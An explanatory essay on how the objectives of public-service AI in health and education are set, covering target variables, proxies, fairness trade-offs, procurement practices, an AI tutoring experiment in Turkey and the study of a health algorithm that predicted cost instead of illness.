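# Who Sets the Objectives of Public-Interest AI Systems in Health and Education

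## What is the objective of a public-service AI system?

Public services use artificial intelligence to rank, score and sort people, and increasingly to advise them. Hospitals use models to pick out patients for extra care, school systems use them to assign places or identify pupils likely to drop out, and welfare offices use them to select claims for investigation. Some of these systems predict something about a person, such as a hospital stay next year, while others allocate something scarce, such as places at a popular school. In both cases, somebody must first decide what counts as a good result. The system's objective is the result that people have set it up to achieve.

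Few services write down the whole objective in one place. Several people may each set part of it. A minister may announce an aim, a data scientist may choose a column of data to represent it, and a manager may decide what happens to people with high scores.

### What "public-interest" means

The phrase "public-interest AI" has several competing uses. *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, distinguishes three: giving universities and civil society the means to build their own systems, applying AI to social problems, and making existing systems less biased. In February 2025, ten states, including France, India and Kenya, signed a Paris Charter on public-interest AI, with commitments to equity, transparency, accountability and sustainability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest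 was adopted*.

A system's purpose and its operators' accountability are better tests of whether it serves the public interest than who owns it. A hospital can buy a privately built model and put it to a use that its patients would endorse, while a ministry can build its own in secret and use it against the people it serves. A system is in the public interest if the deployer (the public body that uses it) can justify the system's purpose to the people it affects on grounds other than profit, and if those people can inspect the results, object, and get the system changed or stopped. Without that second condition, the term "public interest" would mean little. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors warn that the term could become a marketing label.

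### Where the objective sits

The stated purpose is the aim expressed in words, such as shortening waiting times, keeping pupils in school or housing those who most need it. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, treat the choice of purpose as political. Officials choose a manageable part of a large problem such as poverty, and they tend to choose one that suits the tools they already have. A good purpose also does not guarantee good rules. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm did work in the sense that it carried out the rules people had given it.

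To serve its purpose, a predictive system needs a target variable, the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool ranks homeless people in Santa Clara County, California, for permanent housing, and its target is whether a person will become a high-cost user of public services in the next year. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this target may be defensible, since high cost may go with high need and the savings may help others. But it could also give a lower rank to young people who cost little now and may suffer for decades. If nobody has settled this trade-off beforehand, the model's builders make housing policy when they pick the target. Even targets that look clear-cut involve choices. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to predict default and must first decide how many months of missed payments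 count as default.

Most services have several goals, which designers balance using weights and constraints. A weight expresses how much of one good they will give up for another, and a constraint is a requirement they won't trade away. In *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*, Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022) modelled a government that divides health and education subsidies among communities in sub-Saharan Africa. The total budget is a constraint. They judged it too strict to require equal outcomes between neighbouring communities, so they penalised unequal outcomes instead, which lets the model accept some inequality. In their simulations, equality of outcomes was easily lost once the government also gave weight to giving communities equal sums. A naive compromise between the two aims could make outcomes more unequal while doing the communities little good.

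The last element is the threshold, the score above which the service treats a person differently, together with the action that follows. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, trace thresholds to the size of the budget or to a judgement about which mistake is worse: a wrong flag, where the system singles out a case although nothing is amiss, or a missed case. If planners think a missed case does nine times the harm of a wrong flag, they should act whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10, the point at which the expected harms balance (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If they think the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for American criminal justice that put the harm of a missed reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a wrong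 flag, so the threshold could be 28 per cent or about 6 per cent, depending on the estimate.

The same score can lead to different actions. American courts use the same predictions of missed court dates to keep people in jail before trial and to recommend supervised release. According to Liu and colleagues, supervised release has meant counsellors and social services in Queens and electronic monitoring in Cook County.

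A general-purpose model, such as a large language model that a school adapts for tutoring, may have no single target variable that the school chose. Its objective then comes mostly from the written instructions, the examples and ratings developers use to adapt it, and what teachers do with its answers.

### Proxies, and accurate models that fail

Many purposes involve things that nobody can measure directly, such as need or ability, so developers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting the cost of a patient's care to estimate the patient's need. One widely used American health algorithm did this, with bad results. Similarly, developers of pre-trial risk tools cannot observe all crime, so they predict re-arrest (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making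 Algorithms*, 2022).

A proxy may also be more accurate for some groups than for others. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of arrests, where a model that learns from biased records will reproduce the bias in its predictions. Training on more of the same records only makes the model reproduce that bias more precisely. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it, "A poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data".

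A model can predict its target well and still fail its purpose, because developers measure its accuracy against the proxy. Working habits make this worse. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found them flexible about whether a target captured the right concept, but often rigid about accuracy. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another, who worked on a tool that marked essays from one to six, adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the field. The model that scored better on that measure never gave a six. Some pupils would not accept this and submitted 30, 40 or 60 attempts.

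Records also reflect past decisions. If a hospital has always treated certain patients immediately, they will look low-risk in its data, and a model trained on that data might suggest that they can wait. But their risk under the old practice differs from their risk under a new one. Language models now write such analyses, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether their code and explanations account for that difference.

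### One clinic, three rankings

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and money for 100 extra appointments. Its staff can estimate each patient's cost of care next year, the severity of their illness on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chance that an appointment will prevent a hospital admission.

| Patients | Number | Expected cost per patient | Severity | Admissions prevented per 100 appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
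| In intensive specialist care | 100 | $40,000 | 7 | 2 |
| Seriously ill, seldom see a doctor | 100 | $6,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Newly started on insulin | 100 | $4,000 | 4 | 25 |
| Everyone else | 700 | $800 | 1 | 1 |

If the clinic ranks patients by cost, all 100 appointments go to people in specialist care, who already get plenty of attention, and the clinic prevents 2 admissions. If it ranks them by severity, the appointments all go to seriously ill people who seldom see a doctor, and it prevents 10. If it ranks them by expected benefit, the appointments go to people newly on insulin, and it prevents 25. Nobody appears on more than one list, even though all three use the same data and every estimate in the table may be accurate.

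Combining the aims still requires someone to choose how much weight each one gets. If benefit is scored on the same ten-point scale as severity, 25 prevented admissions score 10 and 10 prevented admissions score 4. With equal weight on severity and benefit, the insulin patients score 7.0 and the seriously ill patients 6.5. If the weight on severity rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the scores become 6.4 and 7.0, and all 100 appointments go to the seriously ill patients instead.

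Real rankings overlap more than these, though perhaps less than expected. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics continued to offer help first to the patients most likely to need emergency or hospital care. Others switched to offering it first to the patients whose need for such care would probably fall most as a result. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4 per cent. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and admissions per 1,000 patient-months, against an expected 188.

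That effect looks too large to take at face value. The study did not assign clinics at random, and all but one of its authors work for the company that provides the programme. Only about three in ten patients took part. The study reports 208 fewer visits for those patients, which would average roughly 64 across the whole group, well short of 92.

Better evidence comes from education. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two randomised trials of reminders to renew financial aid applications, covering over 53,000 college students in New York. In the first year, the reminders raised early filing from 37 to 43 per cent. They worked best on students who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to file, and who needed only a push. Reminding the students least likely to file did very poorly, though a college with limited capacity might sensibly consider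 that policy. By choosing well which half of the students to remind, the college could have kept about three-quarters of the gain.

Expected benefit is hard to estimate, however, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five randomised trials. When they gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very good data, ranking by benefit did better than ranking by risk in all five. With realistic data, ranking by benefit was clearly better in only one, a trial of class sizes in Tennessee.

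A clinic might also rank patients by severity on principle, because it thinks the sickest have the first claim. Sharma and Wilder calculated that where ranking by benefit worked at all, a policymaker would usually have to count a gain to a fairly high-risk person (the 75th percentile) at least 4.5 times as heavily as the same gain to a fairly low-risk one (the 25th) before ranking by risk came out ahead. Data can't settle whether that weighting is right. It reflects a strong preference, but people do hold it, and some think the worst-off have a claim however little the help achieves.

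### Two measures of fairness

Whatever a service predicts, people will ask whether it treats groups alike. One measure is whether a score means the same thing in every group. Of the people who score 70 per cent, for example, about 70 per cent in each group should turn out to have the condition. For a yes-or-no flag, the equivalent test is whether the same share of flags is correct in each group. Another measure is whether people without the condition are equally likely to be flagged in every group.

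Both sound like minimum requirements. For example, a model might screen two districts of 1,000 people each for an undiagnosed disease. In North, 500 people have the disease, and in South, 200 do. In both districts, the model finds 80 per cent of the people with the disease, and 80 per cent of the people it flags have it.

- North: 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. The wrong flags fall on 500 healthy people, a rate of 20 per cent.
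- South: 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. The wrong flags fall on 800 healthy people, a rate of 5 per cent.

A healthy person in North is four times as likely to get a wrong flag as one in the other district. The clinic could cut North's rate of wrong flags among healthy people to 5 per cent, or 25 wrong flags, but this would change either how many sick people the model finds or how often its flags are correct. If 80 per cent of flags must still be correct, North can have only 100 correct flags, and the model misses 400 of North's 500 sick people. If the model could still find 400 of them, 94 per cent of North's flags would be correct, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing in the two districts.

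Chouldechova gives the general relation. Write p for the share of a group that has the condition (its base rate), c for the share of flags that are correct and m for the share of true cases missed:

wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m)

If c and m are equal across groups and p differs, the wrong-flag rates must differ, unless the flags are never wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a given score indicates the same chance of having the condition in both groups, the average score among people with the condition and the average among people without it can both match across groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies whether a person or software assigns the scores.

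Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were numerically correct, which was possible because 51 per cent of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants.

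The size of the conflict depends on the gap between the base rates. If 22 per cent of people in North had been ill instead of 50, its wrong-flag rate would have been 5.6 per cent against South's 5, a difference few would call unjust. Consistent with this, *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting supposedly incompatible measures once researchers allowed small differences. When the gap is large, hiding group membership from the model does not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if base rates differ, removing all information about group from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

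When fairness measures conflict, the choice between them depends on the action the system informs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal rates of wrong flags for detention, and, for a score that a doctor reads, that the same score mean the same thing in every group. All three measures rely on the target variable being accurate. If doctors in South diagnose the disease less often, the cases the model misses there will also be missing from the records, and the fairness figures will make the model look fairer than it is.

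### Choosing, limiting and checking

Choosing an objective, limiting it, and checking afterwards whether it was met are separate acts. The clinic's managers might choose to prevent as many admissions as possible. A health authority might then require that at least 40 of the 100 appointments go to patients with a severity of 8 or more. The authority can see that its rule lowers the expected number of prevented admissions from 25 to 19. A year later, an auditor might check whether admissions fell.

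Doing one of these well does not make up for doing another badly. Under the cost ranking, the rule of 40 would raise the number of prevented admissions from 2 to about 5, but cost would still be the wrong thing to rank by. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would pass that ranking. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets out a more demanding check, which tests a model against several acceptable proxies and against an outcome it should not be predicting. At the clinic, the auditor could compare the scores with later admissions and nurses' assessments as well as with bills. To learn whether the appointments helped, the auditor would also need to know how similar patients fared without one.

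## Who sets the objectives in practice?

At the imaginary clinic, managers chose the ranking and a health authority limited it. In a real public service, more people shape the objective. Whoever announces the purpose usually leaves the details to officials, vendors and data scientists, and front-line staff have to work with the result.

### From a national aim to a hospital queue

In July 2023, for example, NHS England, the national body of the English National Health Service (NHS), launched a £21 million fund to bring AI into chest diagnostics, including lung cancer detection. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the twelve regional networks that took part.

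NHS England wrote the aims, which were more efficient diagnosis, smaller backlogs, shorter waits and less pressure on staff. It also decided which suppliers could bid. Regional panels, made up largely of clinicians and technical staff, then wrote the detailed specifications and scored the bids. Some panel members said they lacked the knowledge to tell one bid from another. Every panel had to consider equity, but interviewees said this generally made no difference to the choice, and some saw it as "box-ticking".

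Sixteen suppliers bid, and the ten networks chose only two. Those two companies had designed the models, so they had a large say in what counts as a suspicious chest scan in much of England. Networks and hospitals decided the rest, including which age groups to cover, which staff could see the output and how it would change the order of work. One network sorted scans into critical, high and standard categories, and staff reported on the critical ones first.

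Staff had to read each scan themselves before they looked at the AI's reading, and their own view took precedence. That rule protects the diagnosis, but a tool that sorts the scans still affects who waits, because it sets the order before any radiologist has looked at them.

By June 2025, the tools were running in 43 of the 66 hospital trusts in the programme. NHS England, which chose the aims, also planned to check whether they were met. It had asked for figures on the tools' benefits before launch and every six months afterwards, but seven networks had trouble supplying them. Four networks planned to tell patients about the AI through posters, leaflets or social media, and two had no plans to tell them.

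### Who has a say inside an agency

National bodies can also use funding to influence local aims. Levy and colleagues recount how US federal funding led local police departments to develop surveillance programmes after the attacks of September 2001. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports a related complaint from a research and development employee at a US agency, whose colleagues were tired of hearing it. "This seems to be all about us", the employee said, explaining that the agency built tools more to meet its own targets, including federal ones, than to help the people it served.

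Kawakami and colleagues wanted to interview people with power over public AI because most earlier research had asked people affected by it. They wrote to 19 US agencies that had used or considered AI in services such as child welfare, and three agreed to take part. The 16 interviewees were six agency leaders, six people who build or evaluate models, two front-line managers and two front-line workers.

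Leaders could stop a project outright. One agency built a model to score reports of possible child maltreatment but never used it because a director objected. The director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, had personal experience of child services, and doubted that the algorithm would have helped. The manager of the development team thought the director was mistaken, because the model would have rated the director's case as extremely low risk.

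Front-line staff had much less influence. Developers asked front-line managers whether the variables with the most weight in a model made sense, and they asked some workers to try a nearly finished tool. Neither group had a say in what the model should predict, or in whether workers could use their own judgement about its output. One worker said that colleagues took part in a pilot without evaluating the tool. They may have been short of time, afraid of insulting the developers or unsure what feedback the developers wanted.

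Leaders and developers tended to attribute front-line objections to a poor understanding of AI or a fear of losing jobs, but the workers talked about unreliable data and the extra work of entering it. One worker expected lawyers to cite a low risk score in court to get children returned to a home that caseworkers considered unsafe. This is a problem with the objective because it concerns the action that the score triggers. The people best placed to foresee it became involved only after others had settled the design.

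Affected people had even less say. One agency took advice from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people with experience of foster care. Staff at another wanted to involve the community but had not worked out whom to invite, how to pay them or how to hold meetings outside office hours.

The study is small. The researchers reached front-line staff at only one agency and interviewed nobody from the communities concerned. Their findings can't show how often agencies exclude these groups, but they do show that an agency can sincerely say it consulted its staff when the consultation came too late to affect the aim.

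### How a goal becomes a target variable

Agency leaders usually hand their developers a goal and leave them to translate it into a target variable. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas follow one such translation from start to finish. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American company. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold those details to car dealers as leads. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying.

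The goal changed several times:

1. The business team decided that a good lead was a person who could get a loan from the dealer.
2. Dealers had different rules, so the task became to match each person with a dealer likely to approve the loan.
3. Few dealers shared their decisions with the company, so the team turned to credit scores as a proxy.
4. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Analysts believed that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the task became to predict who was above 500.

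The last version failed. Many people fell in the range that straddled 500, and the model could separate them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project two months later.

Each step was a sensible response to a shortage of data, but by the end the project was no longer about matching people to dealers. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one bad credit score from another, and no longer about good leads. "Quality" had never meant a loan that suited the borrower at any stage of the project.

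This was a private company with a commercial aim, and a public agency might face more questions. But both face the same pressure to use whatever data is available. The data scientists in education and health care whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed were similarly flexible about their targets.

### When buying a system means buying a policy

Many agencies never go through this process because they buy a ready-made model. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that these agencies are buying a set of policy decisions without noticing. One of their examples is COMPAS, a criminal-justice risk score. When a defendant in Wisconsin challenged its use in sentencing, the courts could not establish how the score took gender into account. Yet the US government's lawyers called the use of gender in such scores a serious constitutional question. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude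 that the state had left the decision about how to use gender to the vendor.

Another example is a fraud-detection system for US food stamps. In 2002, the Department of Agriculture relied on it to bar several grocers who served mainly Muslim East African communities from the program. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women shopped together, families without cars made fewer and bigger trips, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger regard the choice to apply one model of normal shopping to everyone as a policy decision.

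American law makes such decisions easy to miss. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but contracts and internal management are exempt. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. The Internal Revenue Service has described its predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that it can develop without public feedback.

As a result, the deployer may never have written down the system's objective. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania could provide both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure success.

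One objection is that agencies buy ready-made systems because they lack the staff to build or inspect them, and that public purchasing is already slow. Mulligan and Bamberger agree that agencies lack staff, and suggest that they share teams of technical experts. They would also reserve the fuller process for design choices that amount to policy, such as those that limit an agency's future discretion. That seems reasonable, though someone has to inspect a system before they can tell whether it involves such choices.

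More recent interviews suggest that many purchases receive no such inspection. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, spoke to 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to build AI. For a large purchase, a city usually invites bids, and a committee scores them, typically on cost, security and ease of use. Officials tend to assume that software does what its makers say, so they seldom ask whether a model predicts the right thing. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

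In many cities, employees can buy anything below a set price with an official payment card, and can use free tools without telling anyone. One procurement director said price limits are meant to sort purchases by risk. But price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, since a free chatbot can give bad advice to thousands of people. In one city, departments such as the police and the public schools didn't have to consult the technology office before buying. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

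Cities that ask vendors questions may not get answers. An official told Kawakami and colleagues about a system that rated the condition of roads. A city councillor noticed that its scores were directing investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods, and the vendor refused to explain why, saying the information was proprietary. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, without telling the city.

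A coalition of US state and local governments wrote a standard form with 23 questions for AI vendors, which more than 300 public bodies now use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Governments wanted to use the forms to check products, but vendors often treated them as marketing and left out details of design and testing. The forms are voluntary and often public, so a vendor that answers frankly risks helping its competitors or providing material for a lawsuit. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better as a starting point for discussion, followed by independent testing. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices.

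### Who chooses for schools

State education departments write many of the broad aims for AI in American schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares their guidance documents and finds that 86 per cent mention preparing pupils for work. These aims are general enough to fit almost any product. For example, Oklahoma promises in its guidance to prepare pupils for an "AI-driven future", and Maine mentions teachers' productivity, simpler administration and personalised learning.

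State guidance is weaker on how to choose an AI system. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina provide scoring guides that a school district can use to compare vendors, but many states give no practical advice on buying AI or evaluating it afterwards. Technology staff will probably do much of the vetting, yet only a third of the guidance documents address them directly.

So the choice falls to districts, some of which have banned pupils from using generative AI altogether. Elsewhere, according to *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), companies market products to districts, administrators choose among them, and teachers use what they are given. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), several teachers said their school or district had left them out of decisions about tools built on language models. Many doubted the tools' makers had any concrete educational goal, and one wondered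 whether anybody had "thought about education" before releasing them.

Even a careful vetting process can leave teachers worse off. One teacher complained that she could no longer use apps her pupils had enjoyed because nobody had vetted them. Central vetting may catch a bad product, but it also leaves the decision to people further from the classroom.

Teachers are sometimes also the people a system evaluates. Houston's school district used a system that scored teachers partly on their pupils' test results to help decide bonuses and dismissals. The teachers' union sued, and Mulligan and Bamberger note that in a 2017 settlement the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers primarily because of their scores. The settlement changed the system's objective by limiting how the district could use the scores, even if the formula stayed the same.

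### Layers of control in a chatbot

Tutors and health assistants built on general-purpose models complicate the picture, because several parties shape the objective at different points. For a maths tutor, the division might look like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training and general rules of behaviour | The model's developer | How readily the model helps, and what it refuses to do |
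| Standing instructions that accompany every conversation | The vendor of the tutor | Whether it gives answers or only hints |
| Contract | The school authority | Which pupils use it, and what evidence of learning the vendor must supply |
| Use in class | The teacher | Whether pupils try a problem alone first |

Some developers publish their rules of behaviour, and a few have asked the public for input. A developer's objectives can conflict with a vendor's. For example, a pupil might tell an AI tutor that homework is due in ten minutes and ask for the answer. The developer has trained the model to be helpful, but the vendor has instructed it to give hints. Developers generally train their models to put a vendor's instructions ahead of a user's wishes, within limits the developer sets, so a clear instruction to give hints should prevail. If the vendor has only written "be a supportive tutor",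 what counts as support will depend on the model's training.

A hospital chatbot instructed to reduce calls to a busy switchboard might reassure a worried patient, while the same model instructed to catch emergencies might send that patient to a doctor.

Many hospitals now face these choices. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 77 per cent used generative AI in 2025. An earlier survey had put the figure at 32 per cent in 2024. About a third had a chatbot for patients.

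Outside companies have a larger role in generative AI than in older kinds of hospital AI. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 per cent used tools from third parties, 61 per cent used tools from the company that supplies their electronic patient records, and 29 per cent had developed some themselves. For predictive models, the records companies were the most common source. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, for instance by rewriting its instructions. If so, many hospitals write part of the objective themselves. However, the survey covered only who had developed the tools, not who had decided what they were for.

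### One model, two sets of instructions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how much difference the instructions can make in a randomised experiment at a large high school in Turkey. A scientific journal published the study in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They were in the ninth to eleventh grades, and the experiment covered four 90-minute maths sessions.

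Some classes practised with a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others had a version with instructions to act as a tutor and give hints without revealing the answer. Both ran on GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI. The remaining classes practised without AI. Afterwards, all the pupils took a test on the same material without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

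| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with pupils without AI | Test score, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

For every 10 practice problems that pupils solved working alone, those with the plain chatbot solved about 15 and those with the tutor about 23. A school that judged the products on practice would have been very pleased with both. If it had used the test instead, it would have rejected the plain chatbot and found no gain from the tutor.

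*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper, suggests that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", and that the tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm to their learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils with AI were too optimistic about their learning, so a survey of pupils' satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment shows that a model's instructions can matter a great deal even when the model itself stays the same. Researchers wrote the instructions here, but in an ordinary purchase the vendor would write them, and the school might never see them. The experiment covered only one school, one subject and four sessions, and its model is now several generations old. A better model might explain more clearly, or students might be more tempted to rely on it instead of doing the work themselves.

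Later research broadly supports the distinction, though the results are less consistent. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review, found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of more than 800 papers. None of the 20 measured the effects on pupils in American schools. Tools with teaching safeguards, such as step-by-step reasoning in place of direct answers, looked more promising than general-purpose ones.

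In November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education updated the review under the same title to cover 52 such studies, including five new ones of pupils in American schools. The hub still warned against applying the findings to American schools in general. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that pupils generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The economist David Deming recalls in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) that the few good studies he could find in January showed clear harm from AI without safeguards. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomised trials, and they gave him some cause for optimism.

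Calling a product a "tutor" doesn't guarantee that pupils will learn from it either. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, a little maths practice with an AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle school pupils. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. The students differed in age as well as in the tool they used, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A school authority that wants pupils to learn, and not only to finish their exercises, would do well to require a test without AI in the contract.

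## What happened when a health algorithm predicted cost instead of illness?

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex health needs, in which dedicated nurses help coordinate treatment and primary care doctors keep extra appointments free. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The product predicted how much patients would cost, but health systems treated its scores as a guide to how much care patients needed.

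The researchers studied the product at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile, roughly the top 3%, automatically became candidates for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The sample included 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the scores, the data that went into them and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely see. They compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

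At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. This kind of count can miss illness among people who seldom see a doctor, because conditions appear in the records only after diagnosis. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this problem in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* and advise health organisations to check a score against several measures of health. The 2019 study checked the score against blood tests and blood pressure readings. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure, and higher cholesterol. Judging by earlier long-term research, the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

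To see how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic candidates from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure shows how large the bias was, but a better model would probably not have reached it, because the swaps relied on how ill patients actually turned out to be, and no model has that information in advance.

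### How an accurate forecast went wrong

The developer had trained the model on insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients therefore cost nearly the same as White patients with the same score, but they were sicker.

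Both things could be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. A manager could easily miss this gap in the hospital's overall figures, where Black patients cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Black patients were also sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, so the gap appears only in a comparison of patients with similar levels of illness.

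The study did not establish why spending differed. It suggests that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, even with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust may also contribute. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The pattern of spending fits these explanations, since Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis.

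The developer had left race out of the model's data, but the model still reproduced the differences in spending. Routine accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted cost well. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that a person has to state what the model should predict and then test its predictions against that.

### The same patients, three targets

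To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. For the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

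| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three models, which perform similarly on most outcomes. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group is nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the total-cost model. Even a hospital that cared only about money had little reason to prefer the total-cost model. Savings would have to come mainly from avoidable emergencies and admissions, and the chronic-conditions model identified almost as much of that spending.

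Later work using a different statistical measure points to the same conclusion. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a clear difference between high-risk Black and White patients when researchers used predicted cost to define the high-risk group, but no detectable difference when they used predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained with either target.

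### Why cost looked reasonable

The developer chose cost as the target, following the rest of the industry. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used risk models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

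Cost is also convenient. Obermeyer told the magazine that it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Illness is harder to reduce to a single number, and a model's builders must decide which conditions count and how much.

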